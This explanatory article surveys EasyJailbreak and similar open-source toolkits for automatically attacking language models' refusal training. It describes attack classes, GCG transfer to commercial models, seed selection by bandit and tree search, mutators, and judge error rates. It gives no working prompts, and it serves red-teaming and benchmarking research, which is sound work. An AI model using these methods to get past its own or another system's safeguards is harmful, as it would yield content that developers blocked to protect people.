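# EasyJailbreak and other open-source jailbreak toolkits from Chinese research groups

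## What jailbreak toolkits are and why they appeared

A jailbreak toolkit is a software library that collects published methods for getting a language model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse, and runs them through one interface. Users can measure how well a model's safeguards resist attacks, or compare one attack with another. One example is EasyJailbreak, a Python package from two Chinese research institutions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented it as a common framework for about a dozen attacks that had appeared in separate papers.

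### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

A large language model first learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it objectionable. Developers then give the model safety training so that it declines certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. This training typically adjusts the model towards responses that people, or another AI system, rate as better. Afterwards the model usually refuses plainly harmful requests. Developers often add filters, separate from the model, that check what goes into it and what comes out.

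A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safety training was meant to prevent. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after its release in November 2022. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified version of a request that the model would refuse. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original request. Wei and colleagues did not grade the answers for quality or accuracy because they were testing only whether the refusal had failed.

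They also offered two explanations of why jailbreaks work. The first is "competing objectives." Developers train a model to follow instructions, continue text plausibly and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The second is "mismatched generalization." A model learns from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it can understand kinds of input that it never learned to refuse. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the test requests, and on all 32 that came from the developers' own safety testing. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two explanations.

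Red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. AI companies at first did this mostly by hand, but *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) observes that manual red teaming cannot cover the full range of inputs a model might receive. Researchers therefore turned to automated red teaming, in which a program produces the attacks on the model under test, called the victim model.

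Attacks differ in how much access to the target model they require. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, which any chat user can see. A white-box attack also uses the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the output. Outsiders can run white-box attacks only on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

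That restriction only partly protects closed models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a white-box attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), ran it on open-weight models, and then tried the resulting prompts on commercial ones. At least one prompt worked for 86.6% of the test requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, and 2.1% on Claude 2.

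### Three classes of attack

Zhou and colleagues sort jailbreaks by how the attacker arrives at the prompt:

- **Human design:** a person writes the prompt, often around a role or a fictional scenario.
- **Long-tail encoding:** the attack recasts the request in a form that safety training rarely covered, such as a cipher or a language with little written text, but that the model can still interpret.
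- **Prompt optimization:** a program searches for a prompt that works, guided by gradients, by a genetic algorithm or by another language model's scores.

The long-tail encoding category essentially covers attacks that exploit mismatched generalization. The categories overlap, however. EasyJailbreak classifies its version of the attacks from *Jailbroken* as human design, although many of its variants are encodings. The categories also don't reflect how much access an attack needs. GCG and PAIR are both optimization attacks, but GCG needs the victim model's gradients, while PAIR needs only its replies.

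The classes also differ in speed. A human-designed attack usually needs one written prompt and little computing time, but Zhou and colleagues warn that its success rate may drop sharply as developers update their models. Prompt optimization was the slowest class in their tests, taking 764.4 hours on the smaller of two Llama 2 models.

### How an attack gets a score

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack succeeds. Something has to decide what counts as success, and that is the judge. It may be a simple rule, such as a search for typical refusal phrases, or a classifier trained for the purpose, or a general language model with scoring instructions. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a formula for the common case in which an attack may try several times on each request. In slightly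 simplified form it is:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\,\right]$$

*n* is the number of test requests, *K* is the number of attempts allowed on each, *q*ᵢ is a request and *y*ᵢₜ is the victim's response on attempt *t*. The judge *J* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The bracketed term is 1 if any attempt on that request succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

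The ASR for the same attack on the same model depends on how many attempts the test allows and how successes are counted. Suppose a test has five requests and allows three attempts on each, and the judge accepts only the second response to request 1 and all three responses to request 3. The attack succeeded on two of the five requests, so the ASR is 40%. With a single attempt per request, only request 3 would have counted and the ASR would be 20%. Dividing successful responses by all responses would give 4 out of 15, or about 27%.

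The gap can grow very large with more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues give an example where each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The expected ASR is 1% with one attempt but 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, with 90 attempts, even though the attack is no more likely to succeed on any single attempt. Mazeika and colleagues define ASR differently, taking one response to each attack prompt and measuring the share of prompts that elicit a given harmful behavior.

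The choice of judge matters at least as much. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the success criterion that researchers care about from the judge used to measure it, often poorly. Translation attacks show how much the two can differ. Yong and colleagues reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues later tested translation into four such languages on three open-weight models. The attack scored 96.0% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model rated how specific and convincing the answers were.

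### A field without a common test

In 2023 and early 2024, most groups that published an attack chose their own way of testing it. *Jailbroken* and the GCG paper, both from July 2023, used almost entirely different methods. *Jailbroken* tested commercial models with 32 requests adapted from the model developers' red teaming and 317 generated by GPT-4, and sorted each outcome into refusal, on-topic answer or unclear. The GCG paper used a newly written set of requests, worked mainly on the open-weight models Vicuna and Llama 2, and counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success.

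Even within the GCG paper, the evaluation method differed between models. Zou and colleagues set the GPT and Claude models to give deterministic answers. For Google's PaLM 2, they sampled eight answers and counted a success if any of them complied.

Mazeika and colleagues reviewed ten papers on automated attacks and found at least nine distinct evaluation setups. They also found that earlier work had overlooked the maximum length of the victim model's response. Changing this setting alone could move the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges then in use. Readers could therefore learn little about which of two attacks was stronger by comparing their published ASRs.

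Researchers could get around this by rerunning the older attack under their own conditions, but they often had to rewrite it from the description in the paper. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 382 papers on language-model safety from November 2022 to November 2024, excluding those that introduced benchmarks, and found that only 44% had an accessible official code repository. Of these papers, 246 were about jailbreaks, but the sample also covers hallucination and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes), so the figure is not specific to jailbreaks. The papers came from curated reading lists, and obscure papers may well have code available less often.

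Some of this withholding was deliberate. Wei and colleagues left out the exact prompts for their strongest attacks to make misuse harder. Such caution also made results harder to check. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists withheld prompts, closed code and commercial models that change over time among the reasons why others could not reproduce much of the work.

### AdvBench

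The closest thing to a shared test was AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG. One part contains 500 harmful strings, and an attack succeeds only if the target model reproduces the string exactly. The other part contains harmful behaviors written as instructions, and the attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The GCG paper reports 500 behaviors, but the released file contains 520, as *SEMA* (2026) notes.

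These instructions became widely used. Zhou and colleagues chose them to test EasyJailbreak because many of the attacks in the package had already used them. *ECHO* (2026), which introduces a newer attack, still uses AdvBench, the only benchmark shared by all six attacks in its comparison.

AdvBench is a flawed benchmark. A language model generated its 520 requests, and Souly and colleagues found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. An attack that does well on that subject is therefore credited for it 24 times. To avoid such repeats, some researchers, including Nguyen and colleagues in 2026, use a subset of 50 requests. Zou and colleagues themselves scored some experiments on 100 behaviors and others on 388. Two papers that both report an ASR "on AdvBench" may therefore have tested different requests.

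### What EasyJailbreak was for

A team from Fudan University in Shanghai and Shanghai AI Laboratory published the EasyJailbreak paper on 18 March 2024. They released the Python package with a demonstration website and the outputs of their experiments. They wrote that attacks were hard to compare fairly because researchers had tried them on different data and different victim models, and that rebuilding an attack without its source code was slow and prone to error.

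EasyJailbreak splits every attack into the same four kinds of component (Selector, Mutator, Constraint and Evaluator) so that attacks can share code. Each published attack is then a recipe, meaning a particular combination of components. For their own comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran eleven recipes on ten models with AdvBench as the test set, and scored all the results with the same judge.

Zhou and colleagues designed EasyJailbreak to standardize benchmarking, so that developers could find and repair weaknesses in their models, and to make new attacks easier to build. A researcher could write only the new part of an attack and take the rest from the library, which in the paper's words "lowers the development barrier for new attacks". The project page puts this second purpose first, describing EasyJailbreak as a framework that generates jailbreak prompts by assembling different methods,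 intended for researchers and developers in language-model security. In their ethics statement, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the package could serve attackers as well as defenders. They call for responsible disclosure, in which developers hear of a weakness before the public does, and for use that strengthens defenses.

It is unclear whether toolkits made attacks easier, and for whom. A toolkit that makes attacks easier for researchers may also make them easier for anyone else who can install a Python package. EasyJailbreak's recipes include a reconstruction of attacks from *Jailbroken*, which had withheld its strongest prompts. But many of the attacks were already public, and some had their own code, so how much a toolkit adds depends on how hard they were to run before.

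Toolkits do not seem to have made evaluation uniform. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two benchmarks from other groups, appeared at about the same time as EasyJailbreak and were also candidates for a standard, each with its own test requests and judges. More than two years later, *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on defenses, credits both HarmBench and EasyJailbreak as important infrastructure but still describes jailbreak evaluation as inconsistent from study to study. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) likewise finds that existing benchmarks differ in how they define harm, construct attacks, choose the systems to test and score the responses.

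## How EasyJailbreak divides an attack into parts

EasyJailbreak treats an attack as a cycle in which the program picks a prompt, changes it, discards versions that look useless, tries the rest on the victim model and judges the replies. Zhou and colleagues place this cycle between a preparation stage, in which the user supplies the material, and an output stage, in which the program produces a report. The scheme suits attacks that search for a working prompt better than it suits those that send a ready-made prompt, which make up half of the package.

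### Preparation

A run needs requests, seeds and models. Users can load the requests from a standard set such as AdvBench or from their own file. A seed is a prompt template with a gap for the request. According to EasyJailbreak's documentation, seeds can come from earlier papers, random strings of tokens (the word fragments a model reads), or a language model that writes them on demand.

An attack uses up to three models: the victim, a model that writes new prompts, and a model that judges the replies. One model can do two of these jobs, as in the paper's usage example, where the same model writes and judges. The GCG recipe needs a white-box model to supply gradients, but the documentation lists the target as a separate model, which need not be white-box. This allows transfer attacks like those Zou and colleagues ran from open-weight models to commercial ones.

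The choice of seeds can greatly affect how well an attack works. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced an attack that EasyJailbreak includes as a recipe and from which it takes many of its parts. They tested it on 46 requests for which all 77 of their human-written templates had failed against a small Llama 2 model, allowing up to 500 queries per request. Starting from the five templates with the best record on other requests, GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46, after about 22 queries on average. Starting only from templates that had never worked on that model, it succeeded on 21 and averaged 359 queries.

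EasyJailbreak stores each request in a record that also has fields for the prompt, the victim model's replies and the judge's verdicts. The components pass lists of these records to one another. Because they share this format, a user can replace one component without rewriting the rest.

### One round of the loop

The fullest description of the loop is in the project's README file, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The Selector chooses prompts, the Mutator changes them, and the Constraint filters the results. The surviving prompts go to the victim model, and the Evaluator (EasyJailbreak's name for the judge) scores the replies. The scores go back to the Selector for the next round.

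| Step | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | The pool of candidate prompts and the results of earlier rounds | One prompt or a small group |
| Mutator | The chosen prompts | New variants |
| Constraint | The new variants | The variants that pass its test |
| Victim model | A variant with the request filled in | A reply |
| Evaluator | The reply and, for some judges, the request or a reference answer | A verdict of success or failure, or a score |

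Suppose the Selector picks one template from a pool of 50 and the Mutator makes three variants of it. The Constraint discards one variant because it has drifted off topic. The victim model refuses the second and answers the third, so the Evaluator records one failure and one success. In a recipe such as GPTFuzzer, the successful variant joins the pool, and later rounds can build on it.

The loop ends when it reaches a limit. For the GPTFuzzer recipe, the user can cap the number of queries, successes, refusals or rounds.

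According to EasyJailbreak's documentation, the Evaluator's output is used to guide later rounds, stop a run early, and measure how well the attack did. A judge that wrongly accepts a reply can end the search before it has found a working prompt, or fill the pool with prompts that don't work. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues applied a common judge only after the attacks had finished, so the recipes still used different judges while the attacks ran.

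### How the Selector chooses

Selection matters most when each prompt can produce several others. If every prompt yields four variants, a single starting prompt leads to 1,024 new prompts in the fifth round alone, and testing each one requires a query to the victim model.

Random and round-robin selection ignore earlier results. Random selection gives every prompt in the pool an equal chance, while round-robin works through the pool in order and then starts again.

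The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule does use earlier results. It comes from research on "bandit" problems, which are named after slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know how often each machine pays out must divide plays between the machine with the best record and machines that have had too few plays to judge. The standard version, UCB1, gives each option a score and picks the highest:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar{r}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}}$$

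Here $\bar{r}_i$ is the average result of seed *i* so far, or its success rate if a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. $n_i$ is the number of times the Selector has picked that seed, and *N* is the total number of picks it has made. The square-root term is a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as a seed gets more trials.

Take three seeds that the Selector has tried 10, 5 and 1 times, with 4, 1 and 0 successes. *N* is 16, and the scores are:

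| Seed | Tries | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

UCB1 picks seed C, which failed on its only attempt, because one failure is weak evidence about its success rate. If C fails three more times, its score falls to 1.21 while B's rises slightly to 1.29, so the Selector picks B next. Seed A has the best record, but UCB1 passes over it for now because earlier attempts already give a fairly good estimate of its success rate.

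Yu and colleagues use a slightly different formula in GPTFuzzer:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

Adding 1 to the number of tries keeps the score defined for a template that hasn't been tried yet. The constant *c* sets how much weight uncertainty gets, so a larger *c* makes the search explore more instead of exploiting what has already worked. In the example above, this version also picks C when *c* is 1, but it picks A when *c* is below about 0.42.

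EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", picks by weighted lottery. Each seed has a weight, and in the standard form of the algorithm the chance of picking seed *i* from a pool of *M* is:

$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{M}$$

The first term favors seeds with high weights, and the second gives every seed some chance of being picked. After a success, EXP3 raises the weight of the seed it picked, by more if that seed was unlikely to be picked. *Selector Module*, EasyJailbreak's documentation page for these rules, describes EXP3 as meant for adversarial settings. Unlike UCB1, EXP3 does not assume that each option has a steady success rate.

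### Tree search

Yu and colleagues found that UCB may keep returning to a seed that succeeds early, and to its descendants, while neglecting better seeds elsewhere in the pool. To counter this, they developed MCTS-Explore, a rule based on Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching set of options by following the most promising branches.

The original seeds are the first branches of the tree, and each successful variant becomes a new branch on the prompt it came from. The search starts at the root and moves at each fork to the branch with the highest UCB-style score. Ordinary tree search always continues to the end of a branch, so it never again picks a prompt that already has descendants. MCTS-Explore can stop early, with a set probability, and pick one of those prompts. It also reduces the reward for a success as the line of descent gets longer, down to a minimum, which makes the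 search less likely to stay within one family of prompts.

Yu and colleagues compared the rules on 100 requests against the same small Llama 2 model. The best single template found by tree search had an ASR of 60%, compared with 55% for UCB, 37% for random selection and 29% for round-robin. When a success with any of the five best templates counted, the figures were 87%, 81%, 55% and 59%, in the same order. Tree search and UCB, which used earlier results, clearly did better than the two rules that ignored them. The advantage of tree search over UCB is less certain, because Yu and colleagues report no range of error and tested the rules on only one model.

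EasyJailbreak takes two more selection rules from other attacks. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), an extension of PAIR, uses score-based selection, which keeps several of the highest-scoring prompts rather than just one. GCG uses loss-based selection, which starts from a reference response that the attacker wants the victim model to produce. It calculates the loss for each prompt, which is lower when the victim model is more likely to give that response, and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. This rule requires white-box access, whereas the other rules need only the results of earlier rounds or a score for each prompt.

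### Origins in software testing

GPTFuzzer takes its name and structure from fuzzing, a software testing technique that dates from 1990. Fuzzing feeds a program many random or partly random inputs to find the ones that make it fail. Yu and colleagues modeled their attack on AFL, a popular fuzzing program. AFL selects an input from a pool, mutates it and runs the software on the result. If the software crashes or follows a path that no earlier input had triggered, the new input joins the pool.

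GPTFuzzer replaces AFL's inputs with prompt templates and the crash with a judge's verdict. But AFL gets information even from runs that don't crash, because it records which parts of the code they reached. Someone who sees only a chat model's replies has no comparable signal, so GPTFuzzer keeps only the templates that succeed. When it tests a template on many requests at once, it keeps the template if at least one request succeeds.

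GPTFuzzer's seed selection, mutation and "judgment model" correspond to EasyJailbreak's Selector, Mutator and Evaluator. Zhou and colleagues credit GPTFuzzer for EasyJailbreak's round-robin, UCB, EXP3 and tree-search selection rules. Yu and colleagues don't mention EXP3 when they describe seed selection in the GPTFuzzer paper, so that rule may have come from the code they released with it.

### Mutators and constraints

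Zhou and colleagues sort their Mutators into three classes. Generation mutators ask a language model to rewrite the prompt, for instance in different words or another language. Gradient-based mutators use a model's gradients to decide which tokens to change. Rule-based mutators apply a fixed transformation, such as a cipher.

A rule-based mutator needs no model, while a gradient-based one needs white-box access. A generation mutator needs an extra language model call for every variant, but it can produce many different variants from one prompt. Yu and colleagues chose generation mutators for GPTFuzzer because the mutations in ordinary fuzzers are designed for binary or structured data and would turn a written prompt into nonsense.

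Mutation is partly random, so some variants are bound to fail. A Constraint removes them before they use up a query. EasyJailbreak has three:

- One asks a language model whether the prompt is still harmful, and removes it if not. A rewrite may have softened the request so much that an answer would prove nothing.
- Another asks whether the prompt is still on topic.
- The last measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable, and removes prompts that score above a threshold. Some developers block high-perplexity inputs because they are often strings of gibberish, so an attacker gains little by sending them.

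The harmfulness test comes from the ReNeLLM attack, and the topic test comes from TAP. None of the package's own recipes uses the perplexity test.

### The report

When the loop stops, EasyJailbreak reports the attack success rate, an average perplexity and, for each request, the prompts, the victim's responses and the judge's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues say the perplexity is that of the responses, but according to EasyJailbreak's documentation, the program calculates it from the final prompts. Low perplexity in the responses would suggest that the victim wrote fluent text, while in the prompts it would suggest that they could pass a perplexity filter.

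Keeping the replies lets another researcher score them again with a different judge without repeating the attack, which would take days of computing for some of these methods.

### How well the attacks fit

The paper gives the number of supported attacks as 11 in its abstract but 12 in its list of features. The component table has 12 recipes, and the benchmark covers all of them except TAP. The table below follows Zhou and colleagues, but for mutators it gives only the number in each recipe. A dash marks an empty slot.

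| Recipe | Selector | Mutators | Constraint | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | – | 0 | – | Phrase matching |
| Jailbroken | – | 12 | – | Language model, verdict |
| DeepInception | – | 1 | – | Language model, verdict |
| Cipher | – | 4 | – | Language model, verdict |
| MultiLingual | – | 1 | – | Language model, verdict |
| CodeChameleon | – | 4 | – | Language model, score |
| PAIR | – | 1 | – | Language model, score |
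| AutoDAN | – | 3 | – | Phrase matching |
| GCG | Loss-based | 1 | – | Match with a set opening |
| GPTFuzzer | Random, round-robin, UCB, EXP3, tree search | 6 | – | Trained classifier |
| ReNeLLM | Random | 6 | Harmfulness | Language model, verdict |
| TAP | Score-based | 1 | Topic | Language model, score |

Every recipe has a judge and all but one have a mutator, but only four have a selector and only two have a constraint. The README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces lists no selector for ReNeLLM, which would reduce the number of recipes with a selector to three. In that version, TAP is the only recipe with all four parts. TAP is also the only recipe missing from the benchmark.

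The type of attack determines which slots are empty. Zhou and colleagues class the first six recipes in the table as human design or long-tail encoding. None of these has a selector or a constraint. They apply one or more fixed transformations to a request, send the result and judge the reply, so they have no pool of prompts to choose from and make little use of the judge's score to guide the attack. ICA, which places examples in the prompt ahead of the request, doesn't need a mutator either. The full cycle applies only to the other six recipes, which all search for a prompt.

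An attack can leave a slot empty and still perform that step. AutoDAN has to select prompts because its genetic algorithm breeds new ones from the most successful, but EasyJailbreak's documentation shows that the AutoDAN recipe contains its own selection function instead of using a shared Selector. PAIR refines each prompt based on previous attempts, so a shared Selector would be of little use. TAP fits the framework much better. The documentation lists its phases as branching, pruning, querying and pruning again, which correspond, in order, to the Mutator, the Constraint, the victim model with its judge, and the Selector.

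Each recipe also has its own code to run the attack, so it is more than a list of interchangeable parts. According to the documentation, this code derives from the original release for several recipes, including AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP. A recipe may still differ from the original attack. For GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues describe five ways of mutating a prompt, while EasyJailbreak's table lists six, including translation, which is not one of the original five.

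The recipes share few attack components. Of the 36 mutators named in the paper's table, only three appear in more than one recipe. No two recipes share a constraint, and random selection is the only selection rule used by more than one. Judges are shared much more widely. Two types, both based on language models, serve eight of the 12 recipes. A researcher building a new attack could save a good deal of work on loading data, connecting to models and judging replies, but would probably still have to write most of the attack itself. The toolkit would save more work if the new attack resembled GPTFuzzer, which has the most ready-made selection rules.

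### TextAttack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) had already built attacks from four kinds of component. Its targets were an earlier generation of language software, such as programs that classify film reviews as positive or negative. An attack makes a small change to a text so that the program gets it wrong. In the paper's example, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in a favorable review changes the classification to negative.

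TextAttack splits an attack into a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. These correspond roughly to EasyJailbreak's Evaluator, Mutator, Constraint and Selector. Morris and colleagues also call their rebuilt attacks "recipes" and released 16 of them. The two papers describe the problem in nearly the same words, including that it is "difficult to compare these attacks directly and fairly". Zhou and colleagues do not cite TextAttack or say where their scheme came from, so any direct influence is unconfirmed.

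TextAttack and EasyJailbreak use constraints for different purposes. In TextAttack, constraints help make an attack valid. If an edit turns a favorable review into an unfavorable one, the program's classification should change, so the change doesn't reveal a flaw. All 16 TextAttack recipes therefore have at least one constraint. A jailbreak prompt can completely reword a request and still count if the reply gives the attacker what the original request asked for. EasyJailbreak uses constraints mainly to avoid wasting queries, and most of its recipes have none. The judge then has to detect any reply that no longer addresses the original request.

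The older attacks were also more alike than jailbreaks are. Eight of TextAttack's 16 recipes use some form of the same search method, which ranks the words in a text by importance and changes them in that order. Jailbreaks range from a single hand-written prompt to a search lasting hundreds of hours, so they are harder to fit into a four-part scheme.

### Whether mutators combine

A shared format lets a user run two mutators one after the other, but the combination may not work better than either mutator alone. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing 12 simple mutators and trying all 132 ordered pairs on the 520 AdvBench requests against three older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model).

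A pair of mutators counted as successful only if both changes were recognizable in the final prompt, since the second mutator can erase the first one's changes. The pair also had to achieve a higher attack success rate than either mutator alone. Depending on the model, between 5% and 14% of pairs met both conditions. In most of the other pairs, the mutators hindered each other or failed to combine. No pair improved results on all three models. The order of the two mutators also mattered.

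The exact percentages depend on how Bugnot and colleagues selected pairs and measured success. For each model, they excluded pairs in which both changes survived less often than in the median pair, which removed about half of the pairs before they compared success rates. They then measured each remaining pair only on the prompts in which both changes had survived, but measured the single mutators on all 520 requests. If the surviving prompts were easier or harder than average, the comparison would be skewed. Even so, mutators are unlikely to reinforce one another in general, because no pair helped on every model.

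GPTFuzzer's results are more favorable to using several mutators. When Yu and colleagues restricted it to one mutator at a time, the best template reached an ASR of between 23% and 47%, compared with 60% when all five were available. But GPTFuzzer tests each new variant and builds only on those that succeed, whereas Bugnot and colleagues applied their pairs in a fixed order with no feedback. They note that an attacker who adapted the sequence to the results might do better. Both findings can hold, because a search can benefit from the few combinations that work even if most fail. A user who assembles a new recipe from EasyJailbreak's parts would need to test the combination on each victim model, because the performance of the separate parts poorly predicts how well they work together.

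## How toolkits decide whether an attack succeeded

A toolkit run can produce thousands of responses, too many for people to read, so toolkits use automatic judges. These judges make mistakes, and switching judges can change the attack success rate more than switching attacks.

### Kinds of judge

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews about 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024. Researchers judged responses in four ways: human annotation, phrase matching, trained classifiers and prompted language models. The team, mostly from Tsinghua University, also released a toolkit that judges finished attacks but does not run them. It offers the three automatic methods and can combine several judges by vote. Human annotation remains the standard for testing the other methods, but it is slow and expensive, and one group in the review paid its annotators $27.50 an hour.

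Phrase matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal such as "I'm sorry." It requires almost no computation, but it fails when a model declines in other words. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children, and phrase matching counted this as a successful jailbreak. Results also depend heavily on which phrases are used. Ran and colleagues tested 11 versions of phrase matching on 1,000 labeled responses, and the share of real successes that each version found ranged from 4% to 94%.

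A trained classifier learns from responses that people have labeled. GPTFuzzer's classifier is a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, trained on about 6,160 labeled responses. Such classifiers run quickly and need little compute, but they may do badly on responses unlike their training data. Commercial moderation services are also classifiers, and they are poor at judging jailbreaks because they check for openly harmful language. OpenAI's service detected only 9% of the real successes in one dataset used by Ran and colleagues and 3% in the other.

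A prompted language model can judge a response by its meaning, but its verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions, and the provider may change the model without notice. It can also accept a response that is on the same topic as the request but doesn't answer it. In another example from Davis and colleagues, a request for ways to secretly mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices produced advice on investigating a hacked wallet, and the judge accepted this as an answer.

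Some judges fall between these last two kinds. Meta made Llama Guard, for example, by further training a chat model to label content as safe or unsafe.

Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes. If five judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. Ran and colleagues combined the five judges with the best average results, but the vote was only 81% accurate on one dataset and 86% on the other, while the best single judges reached 89% and 90%. They suggest that the weaker judges lowered the vote's accuracy.

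### EasyJailbreak's comparison

Zhou and colleagues tested five judges on 400 responses that people had labeled. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that a judge accepts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it accepts as successes.

| Judge | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Time for 400 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matching | 66.75% | 73.98% | 40.20% | 1 second |
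| GPTFuzzer classifier | 90.50% | 84.49% | 3.92% | 15 seconds |
| Llama Guard (7B) | 79.75% | 64.29% | 5.39% | 3 minutes 30 seconds |
| ChatGPT | 85.50% | 85.71% | 14.71% | 3 minutes |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.50% | 94.38% | 7.35% | 12 minutes |

EasyJailbreak scored its benchmark with GPT-4-turbo, the most accurate but slowest of the five judges, using judging instructions from GPTFuzzer. Running 11 recipes once on ten models with all 520 AdvBench requests would give 57,200 responses. At the speeds in the table, GPT-4-turbo would need about 29 hours to judge them, and the classifier about 36 minutes.

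Zhou and colleagues don't say which attacks or victim models produced the 400 responses, or how many people labeled them. The published rates are consistent with 196 successes and 204 failures, a more even split than many evaluations would produce, and accuracy depends on that split. If only 10% of responses were real successes and the error rates stayed the same, the classifier would be about 95% accurate and GPT-4-turbo about 93%, because the classifier produces fewer false positives.

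### From error rates to a reported ASR

Suppose an attack gets one attempt per request and truly succeeds on a share *p* of them. The judge accepts some of the real successes and some of the failures, so the expected result is:

$$\text{measured ASR} = p \times \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p) \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

When 10% of attacks actually succeed, rule matching gives a success rate of about 44% (0.10 × 73.98% + 0.90 × 40.20%). Most of that 44% comes from failed attacks that the judge counted as successes. The table applies the same calculation to all five judges at three true success rates.

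| Judge | True rate 10% | True rate 50% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matching | 44% | 57% | 71% |
| GPTFuzzer classifier | 12% | 44% | 76% |
| Llama Guard (7B) | 11% | 35% | 58% |
| ChatGPT | 22% | 50% | 79% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 16% | 51% | 86% |

Rule matching overstates the success rates of weak attacks and understates those of strong ones. Two attacks with true success rates of 10% and 90% would appear 27 percentage points apart under rule matching, compared with 70 points under GPT-4-turbo. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. This factor is 0.34 for rule matching and 0.87 for GPT-4-turbo.

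False positives also build up when an attack can try many times and needs only one accepted response. If a victim model never complied and the judge's mistakes were independent across attempts, a judge with GPT-4-turbo's false positive rate would still give an ASR of 1 − (1 − 0.0735)¹⁰, or about 53%, after ten attempts per request. The classifier would give about 33%. In practice, the mistakes are probably not independent, since a judge may misclassify similar responses in the same way, so the increase could be smaller.

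Anyone who knows a judge's error rates can run the formula backwards:

$$p = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this correction as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a human-labeled sample and reporting the corrected figure with a confidence interval.

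The correction works only for a judge that does better than guessing, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) expresses as a TPR above the FPR. It also becomes unstable when the two rates are close (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). A 5-point error in the measured ASR becomes an error of about 15 points in the corrected ASR with rule matching, and about 6 points with GPT-4-turbo.

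### Error rates do not carry over

These calculations assume that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate on new responses as on the labeled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states this assumption explicitly for anyone reusing one set of error rates across several models.

EasyJailbreak's results show that GPT-4-turbo's false positive rate as a judge did not stay at 7.35% throughout the benchmark. If it had, even a model that refused everything would have shown an ASR of about 7%, but 12 of the 110 results that Zhou and colleagues report are lower than that, and seven are 0%. This is probably because flat refusals are easy to recognize, so a judge makes fewer false positives on a model that refuses plainly than on one that gives evasive or confused answers.

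The GPTFuzzer classifier also did worse on other data. It found 84.49% of the real successes in EasyJailbreak's test but only 57% and 59% in the two datasets that Ran and colleagues used. Their figures for the second dataset imply a false positive rate of about 8%. For an attack with a true success rate of 80%, the classifier would give an ASR of about 68% with EasyJailbreak's error rates and 49% with those from the second dataset. The responses in EasyJailbreak's test may have been more like the classifier's training data.

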